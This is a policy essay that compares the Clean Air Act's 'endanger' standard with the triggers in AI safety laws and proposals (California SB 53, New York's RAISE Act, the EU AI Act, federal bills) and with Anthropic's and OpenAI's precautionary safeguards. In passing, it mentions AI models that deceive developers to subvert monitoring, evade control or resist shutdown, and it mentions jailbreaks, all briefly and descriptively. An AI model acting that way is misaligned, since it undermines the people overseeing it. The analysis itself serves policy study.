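If EPA had relied on a new scientific finding, it would have had to justify that finding against the record, and the next Administrator could have reversed it. But if the Supreme Court holds that section 202 does not cover climate change, no later EPA can restore the endangerment finding unless Congress changes the law.

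#### The words of 1977 as a limit

EPA now narrows its own authority by treating "may reasonably be anticipated", a phrase Congress added in 1977 for the sake of precaution, as another way of saying "reasonably foreseeable". Courts use foreseeability, part of what lawyers call proximate cause, to decide when a harm is too remote from someone's conduct to hold that person responsible. EPA thinks that too many steps separate vehicle emissions from injury. The emissions mix into the world's atmosphere, the atmosphere warms, and the warming changes weather and sea level, which then injure people. EPA accepts that the 1977 phrase lets it act with less certainty, but says that the phrase does not let it rely on a longer chain of causes.

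EPA is right that certainty and remoteness are different, since a harm can be almost sure to happen and still come about through many steps. But the House committee described the phrase as a way to let EPA act earlier, which is hard to reconcile with reading it as a new restriction. The number of steps also doesn't distinguish greenhouse gases from pollutants that EPA agrees it can regulate. Nitrogen oxides form ozone only after they react with other gases in sunlight, and much of the lead from exhaust apparently reached children through dust on their hands.

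Another part of the 1977 amendments is worse for EPA's argument. Congress told the agency to control substances whose effect on the stratosphere, especially its ozone, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare." Chlorofluorocarbons released anywhere in the world thin the ozone layer, and the extra ultraviolet light that gets through causes skin cancer. Congress evidently did not think the phrase excluded a global and indirect harm. EPA can reply that Congress wrote a separate section for the ozone layer, and replaced it with a new program in 1990, because section 202 did not reach that far. That reply supports EPA's reading of "air pollution" but not of "reasonably be anticipated".

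The challengers also point out that the Act defines effects on welfare to include effects on "weather" and "climate". EPA responds that a 1970 dictionary defined climate as the prevailing weather in a particular region. That definition does little to help EPA's case, since a global change in climate alters the prevailing weather in particular regions.

#### What *Massachusetts* decided

The challengers' best authority is *Massachusetts*, in which the Court wrote that EPA "has the statutory authority" to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA says that the case settled only what "air pollutant" means and left open whether the gases meet the test in section 202. The Court did leave open whether EPA *must* find a danger. But if section 202 covers only local and regional exposure, greenhouse gases could never have met its test, and EPA could lawfully have reached only one answer when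 the Court sent the question back in 2007. *Utility Air* helps EPA somewhat, because the Court said there that "air pollutant" should be read in the context of each section, but that case was about permits for fixed sources.

#### Futility and small shares

For its futility argument, EPA modeled what would happen if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases. In the model, the world would be about 0.037°C cooler in 2100 and the sea about 1.4 cm lower. EPA calls this effect trivial, comparing it with the 0.14°C variation in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025. Actual standards would achieve perhaps half as much.

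The comparison with natural variation is weak because year-to-year swings in temperature do not cancel a permanent shift in the average. The argument that the effect is small by any measure is stronger, and EPA may fairly ask what the country gets for the expense. But that question concerns how strict a standard should be, or whether to have one. If the futility of regulating a source also decided whether it poses a danger, a hundred sources that each cause one percent of a serious harm would all escape regulation. The D.C. Circuit rejected that result for lead, though the source in that case contributed far more to the harm.

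EPA's demand that the endangerment finding and the standards be issued together has a similar effect. Section 202 already makes cost relevant to the timing of standards, and joining the two decisions would make it relevant to the finding as well. EPA's rules before 2009 did make both decisions at once, which supports the claim that this is a natural way to use the section but does not show that the law requires it.

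#### Where the litigation stands

Opponents filed the first challenge in the D.C. Circuit on February 18, 2026, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal. Massachusetts, California and other states followed on March 19. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for briefs on the merits. In June environmental and health groups objected that EPA had not followed adequate procedures, according to *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026).

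On July 29 many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. Menton (2026) quotes their complaint, in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, that EPA had replaced its futility analysis after the comment period with one that used undisclosed methods and data. Judge Wilkey had made much the same complaint about the late studies in *Ethyl*. The objection may carry more weight here because EPA treats futility as an independent reason for repealing the standards. By mid-August the court had neither ruled on the preliminary motions nor scheduled merits briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a site that also favors the repeal. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on November 19.

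### What remains of *Ethyl*'s deference

For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court overruled that case in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that a statute has a single best meaning and that judges must find it themselves. In *Ethyl*, decided before *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit also gave weight to EPA's view when it accepted that "will endanger" means a significant risk of harm. A court today could not accept EPA's reading merely because it was reasonable.

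The holding does not need that support. Wright argued mainly from the ordinary meaning of "endanger" and the words Congress had used in neighboring sections. Under *Loper Bright*, judges are to use these same tools. Congress adopted his conclusion in 1977.

*Loper Bright* also preserved courts' deference to agencies on questions of fact. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review an agency's factual and policy judgments deferentially. A judge reviewing EPA's use of the chamber and isotope experiments today would still ask only whether that use was rational.

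The harder questions involve both meaning and fact, such as whether a particular risk is large enough to count as a danger. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may leave such choices to an agency by using words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". "Reasonably be anticipated" and "in his judgment" look like words of the same kind. Even EPA says that it keeps "a degree of discretion" in applying section 202, and denies only that it may choose what "air pollution" means. A court can therefore rule against an agency that has good evidence of a new hazard without examining the evidence, if it decides that the statute does not cover that hazard.

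The major questions doctrine increases that risk. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the text, to decide a matter of great economic and political significance. EPA now applies this doctrine to its own finding. From 1965 to 2009, it had used section 202(a)(1) in at least 15 rules, all on local or regional pollution. In 2009, a bill requiring EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles passed the House by 219 votes to 212 but never got a vote in the Senate. EPA's standards had also increasingly pushed manufacturers toward electric cars.

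The challengers answer that the Court in *Massachusetts* considered an early form of this argument, taken from a tobacco case, and rejected it for this same section. The Court thought in 2007 that emission standards would not require extreme measures. EPA can say that the electric-car rules proved otherwise. Even so, some commenters thought the doctrine applied only to the standards. On that view, which seems the better one, a court could strike down a standard that in practice forces a change of engine and leave the endangerment finding in place.

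EPA's restriction of lead in gasoline would probably pass the test. It was a major economic decision, but section 211 expressly lets EPA control or ban fuel additives.

### Withdrawing a finding

Under section 202, EPA "shall" set standards, but this duty depends on the Administrator's judgment, and Congress did not say when a later Administrator may revise that judgment. EPA relies on the general rule that an agency with power to decide also has power to reconsider, as long as it explains the change. It adds that the 2024 presidential election was by itself a sufficient reason to reexamine its reading of the law.

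Congress has sometimes prevented such reversals. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to propose a limit within 24 months for each contaminant it "determines to regulate". In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Regan* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could not withdraw such a determination and so avoid the deadline. The Clean Air Act also forbids EPA from relaxing certain vehicle standards that Congress required for named pollutants. Section 202(a)(1) contains no similar restriction.

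A ban on withdrawing findings would also preserve mistakes. The court in *Reserve Mining* offers a better model, since it let either side reopen the timetable if the science changed. A statute could similarly allow an agency to withdraw a finding only if new evidence shows that the danger is absent or much smaller than the agency had thought.

That clause would not have stopped EPA in 2026, because the agency argued that the statute had never covered the hazard and did not claim to have such evidence. Congress can guard against that argument by naming the hazard in the statute. In 2020 it ordered a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling, in a separate law with its own schedule, and the repeal does not affect that program.

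However, legislators cannot name a hazard that nobody has thought of. The *Ethyl* court valued general words like "endanger" because they cover unprecedented dangers. Under EPA's new approach, those words cover only the kinds of danger that people had in mind when Congress passed the law. A legislature that wants to cover new kinds of danger, as it would in a law on future AI capabilities, should say so in the text.

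## What sets off duties in current AI laws and bills

California and New York have laws that name the AI capabilities they fear, including help with biological weapons and escape from human control. The European Union has a law that covers powerful general-purpose models as a category. Regulators in these jurisdictions do not have to argue, as EPA did over greenhouse gases, that an old statute covers a new hazard. But the laws differ greatly in what evidence an official needs to act on a hazard.

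### California, before and after the veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have directly restricted models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. A developer could not have released such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would have judged the risk first. The state's Attorney General could then have sued, and could have done so before any harm occurred if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety.

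Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he wrote that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science", and he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". His position seems to leave more room for prediction than Judge Wilkey's insistence on facts in the gasoline case. Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and a trajectory is a trend projected forward, which *Ethyl* let EPA rely on, among other things. He objected more specifically that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

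Newsom then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. He signed a bill along those lines, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

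| What sets off the duty | Who has it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Having a frontier model | Large developers | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Publish a report on the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Assessing the risk from a model's use inside the company | Large developers | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
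| A critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The first three duties apply without anyone finding that a model is dangerous. The law does define "catastrophic risk", as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

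- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

"Foreseeable" is close in meaning to "may reasonably be anticipated", the Clean Air Act's wording since 1977, but the two phrases have very different legal effects. Once EPA finds that it can reasonably anticipate a danger, it can restrict a product. In SB 53, "foreseeable" mainly determines what a company's own documents must discuss. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its own models and decides what to do about the results.

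A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. This turns the company's published promises into legal duties. But the company may weaken those promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No state official may reject a framework or block a model's release.

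Most of the reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must report that even if nobody has been hurt.

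SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report to the authorities what they reasonably believe is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee's warning could therefore give the Attorney General evidence before any harm occurs, though the Attorney General would have no power under SB 53 to stop the model.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

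New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as lawmakers passed it in 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that, for liability, the bill also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. Ethyl sought a similar threshold when it argued that only probable harm could count as danger.

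Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

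The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate, contains no ban on deployment. It repeats California's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The original also required more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act drops that test, as California did.

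New York has stricter reporting rules than California. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it did. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company more time to investigate before it reports. New York's penalties also rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

From January, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed. The office may write rules that require more reporting or publication, but the act gives it no safety ground for refusing a filing and does not authorize it to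 decide which models are too dangerous to release.

### The European Commission's power to restrict

The EU AI Act (2024) gives regulators considerably more power. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 includes a model in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

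A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the claim. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. Computation therefore creates a presumption that better evidence can override in either direction, whereas the two American states use computation to define which models are covered.

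Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and security, so it does not require past harm.

The Commission may also evaluate a model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce that risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

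"Serious and substantiated concern" is similar to the "reasonable medical concern" that was enough in *Reserve Mining*, though "substantiated" suggests that the Commission needs some support from its own evaluation. The Act attaches this condition to risk-reduction measures but not to a recall, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall because it is more drastic. The Commission can restrict putting models on the EU market, but Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run.

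### What a computation threshold measures

All three laws count the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. For the main training run of a modern language model, engineers commonly estimate

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model that uses a trillion parameters on each of 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

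6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations,

which puts it at the American threshold.

The main advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. An outsider who knows how many chips the company used and for how long can also roughly check the figure. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer, and training computation does well on all three.

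It does less well as evidence of danger. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but the figure describes what went into a model, not what the model can do. It is more like the size of a refinery than the amount of lead in a child's blood. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with

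10^26 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations,

and neither American law would apply to the new model. The EU's lower threshold would still cover it, but only for a few months more.

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers. This technique, called distillation, passes on much of the large model's ability with much less computation. New York's original bill expressly covered some distilled models, but the amended act does not. Both state laws count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. They don't count the computation a model uses while answering, even though using more of it can often let a model solve harder problems.

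Both states' laws also leave out specialized models. They cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained solely on viral genomes would be exempt no matter how much computation it used. Newsom raised this problem in his veto message, and SB 53 does not solve it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation.

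The revenue test leaves a different kind of gap, because a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a risk framework in either state. The company would still have to report on the model when releasing it, and to report incidents.

Thresholds of this kind also produce false positives, because ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations as chips get cheaper. A false positive does little harm if crossing the threshold only requires a published report, but much more if it leads to a ban.

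### Federal power and federal proposals

Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models. President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws (Parekh 2026, *AI*), but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could displace it, and could do the same to New York's act. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill they pass will still have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

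The federal government has nevertheless forced two AI models off the market. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them. Masnick (2026) writes that the controls were triggered by a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the events to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

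Export law is powerful but poorly suited to this purpose, because it exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign users and has no test for danger to the public at home. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts decisions under it from notice and comment and from ordinary arbitrary and capricious review. A developer facing an export order has much less opportunity to challenge the evidence than the companies in *Ethyl*, which could make EPA defend every study in its record.

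#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The second covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying either kind. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty for companies.

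The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Neither the pause nor the ban depends on an official finding that a particular model is likely to hurt anyone. Congress itself would have judged the danger, much as it did when it named hydrofluorocarbons in a 2020 law.

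Naming a capability in a law works less well than naming a chemical, because chemists can determine whether a gas is a hydrofluorocarbon. Human cognitive performance has no agreed measure, and if it means the performance of an average person, the threshold is low. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI is already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize AI that exists today. Because violators could face prison, courts would also expect the definition to tell developers clearly what they may not build.

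The bill also outlaws systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, which are meant to help identify a dangerous system before it becomes superintelligent. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Testers can look for behavior like that, so it is a more workable trigger than general intelligence. But if finding a precursor trait makes a model illegal, developers have a reason not to look for it, much as the duty to list pollutants gave EPA a reason not to admit harm. The bill addresses this by having the agency itself monitor frontier systems at every stage of their development and use.

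#### Amodei's outline

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a government power that would depend more on evidence about each model. The essay contains no statutory text. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, internal use and training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to keep these decisions from being arbitrary or secretive.

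Amodei also proposes blocking models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). In September he had considered an alternative, limiting the computation that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, but it also has an interest in their form, since every rival would have to meet requirements that Anthropic says it already partly follows.

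Regulators have less evidence for deciding whether to block a training run than a release, when they can test the finished model. Before training begins, they have only earlier models, the company's plans and a forecast. Amodei would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model, so the agency would at first depend on the developer's own prediction, much as California does now. During the run, the agency could also test partly trained versions.

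Like "acceptable" in the vinyl chloride case, "unacceptable" requires someone to decide how much risk is too much and whether a model's benefits count in its favor. The outline settles neither question and sets no standard of proof. A separate proposal would require a company that has trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using it to improve later models. This largely avoids the problem because an official would have to find only that the model is much more capable, not that it is dangerous.

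In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

### The triggers side by side

| Law or proposal | Operative words | Who decides | What follows | Can government restrict before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 211 (1970) | "will endanger" | EPA | Control or ban of a fuel or additive | Yes |
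| Clean Air Act, section 211 (since 1977) | "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | EPA | Control or ban of a fuel or additive | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Developer, then a court | No release | Yes, through a lawsuit |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations; "foreseeable and material risk" | Developer | Planning, disclosure, reporting | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same, plus "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred | Developer | Planning, disclosure, faster reporting | No |
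| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations (presumption); "serious and substantiated concern" | European Commission | Testing and mitigation; possible restriction or recall | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | Congress, then a new agency | Ban; pause on other advanced AI | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | "unacceptable risk to the public" | Government agency | Block on release, internal use or training | Yes |

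These texts also differ in what happens when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. Under both versions of the Clean Air Act test, an additive stays on sale until EPA can justify a finding. The EU AI Act likewise leaves a model on the market until regulators can justify a recall, but it makes developers study the risk in the meantime. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, an advanced model would stay off the market until the agency approved it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed a similar principle on the day Amodei published his essay. Deutscher quotes them as writing that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing it.

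## AI developers' decisions to act on capabilities they could not rule out

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied a version of that principle by releasing a model with safeguards meant for models that can help people make biological weapons, although neither company knew whether its model could do so. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July.

### Claude Opus 4

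Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, ties capability thresholds to tiers of protection called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). One threshold covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it explained that a model needs the next tier if it reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

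All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, under which the company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and guards its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defenses against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but warned that near-future models might. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 by the time of release, so it applied the stricter standard and kept testing.

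Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for not waiting. The company's policy allows it to "err on the side of caution" by applying a stricter tier even when it is not sure a model needs it, and starting early gave it time to refine the safeguards before they were needed. The company says it had begun preparing while its best model still fell short of the threshold, because it thought the next models were increasingly likely to reach it.

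Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a voluntary precaution. Under its own summary of the rule, though, the safeguards look compulsory, since a company that cannot tell whether a model needs them has not shown that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic did apply the precaution selectively, releasing Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 after testing both models. It also ruled out the need for anything stricter than ASL-3 for Opus 4 and said it might loosen the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

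The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material as it appears. They target long, step-by-step help that adds to what people can already do without a language model, and don't try to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on most questions in a field, and it paid outsiders to look for them.

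The company protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because weights are very large files, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a terabyte would take about 28 hours to leave.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the company's own disclosure to describe a gap in its classifiers that Anthropic did not find for 11 months. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic then had one of its models search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of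 these, and deliberate testing explained all but 62 of the rest.

That search makes widespread misuse unlikely, though its reliability depends on the model that did the searching. The episode also shows that a cautious threshold for requiring safeguards doesn't protect anyone if the safeguards aren't running. Anthropic rated the risk in February 2026 without knowing about the gap, and had to revise that rating afterwards.

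### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, use a computer terminal and draw on a user's files, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" biological capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a model has that capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this but treated the model as High as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse requests that could serve a weapons program, ran classifiers on it at all times, monitored its reasoning and set up procedures for acting against abusive users.

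A company can lack definitive evidence of a capability whether it faintly suspects the capability exists or is nearly sure of it. In *Ethyl*, EPA also lacked definitive evidence, but it had to conclude that there was a significant risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic went that far. They said, in effect, that they could not rule the capability out. The D.C. Circuit would probably not have accepted that from a regulator as enough to regulate someone else's product.

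A company restricting its own product does not have to justify the decision to a court, and it can choose a restriction with few drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic still sold their models. If their restrictions were unnecessary, the main drawbacks were extra computing and legitimate biology questions that the classifiers blocked. Under the inequality that compares the two kinds of mistake, a restriction with small drawbacks is justified even when the probability of harm is low. The same evidence would have been a much weaker reason to keep either model off the market.

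An outside commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the new model performed similarly to earlier OpenAI models such as o3. If so, OpenAI changed the label more because of its own judgment than because of a jump in ability. Either it should have applied the High label slightly earlier, to o3, or it applied the label slightly too early to the agent. OpenAI gave the same reasons, in nearly the same words, when it treated its next major model, gpt-5-thinking, as High.

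### How the policy changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organized a statement calling the company unsafe. The change matters most when a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready, because the company no longer has to stop and can instead weigh the risk of continuing against the disadvantage of falling behind its rivals.

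Anthropic also began publishing risk reports, in which it rates the chance of catastrophe from several threats in words such as "very low" and "low". The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and included updated capability thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly checked these ratings. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger,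 but the threshold gives no warning if the company cannot tell when a model has crossed it.

A decision from September 2026 resembles the one about Opus 4. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, the company used two biological thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
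| CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Reached |
| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version, Fable 5. It offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity.

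In 2025 Anthropic added stronger protection to Opus 4 before deciding whether it was needed. In 2026 its best judgment was that the model was below CB-2, and it added no new safeguards for biology. This may be reasonable, since the existing safeguards already covered known weapons. But "some uncertainty" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and stronger safeguards are much easier to justify at 40 percent.

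Anthropic's new model was more capable at cyberattacks than any it had previously released. In this area, the company chose "a wider safety margin" and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. This is a margin of safety in the *Lead Industries* sense, because Anthropic already knew the model had dangerous skills and was deciding how much room to leave for error.

### What tests, trials and incidents can predict

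A developer can look for a dangerous capability in several ways before anyone uses it to do harm. None of these methods has a track record of predicting mass-casualty attacks, because there is no series of such attacks to check predictions against. How much to trust each method therefore depends mostly on how many steps separate what it measures from the harm.

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, in which testers give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and count how many it gets right. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't do something, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance. Answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger.

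Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its developer can no longer point to its failures as reassurance, and a much stronger successor would get about the same score. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of automated research, which left the company less confident in its "low" rating there. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities were becoming harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems and concluded in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI matches or surpasses human experts in a growing number of fields. Comparison with experts is therefore becoming less useful for ruling out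 capabilities.

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards. Unlike a fixed test, they can follow up on a promising answer. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because the result depends on the testers' skill and patience. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but attackers with months to work and thousands of accounts may do better than its testers. Three months earlier, a jailbreak of Fable 5 had led to federal export controls.

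A novice trial comes closer to measuring what OpenAI's threshold describes. Researchers give two groups of beginners the same task, one with a model and the other with only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare the results. The control group matters because a model that repeats what anyone can look up adds little danger. The task is usually a harmless substitute or a written plan, so researchers still have to guess how success would carry over to a real weapon.

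Small trials can also miss a serious effect. Suppose that one beginner in ten could complete a dangerous task with a model's help. The chance that nobody succeeds in a group of 20 is

0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent.

A trial could thus well have no successes even though the model could help thousands of people if a few hundred thousand tried. Du Pont's study of 150 people was similarly too small to provide much evidence about lead's effects on the most exposed fraction of the population.

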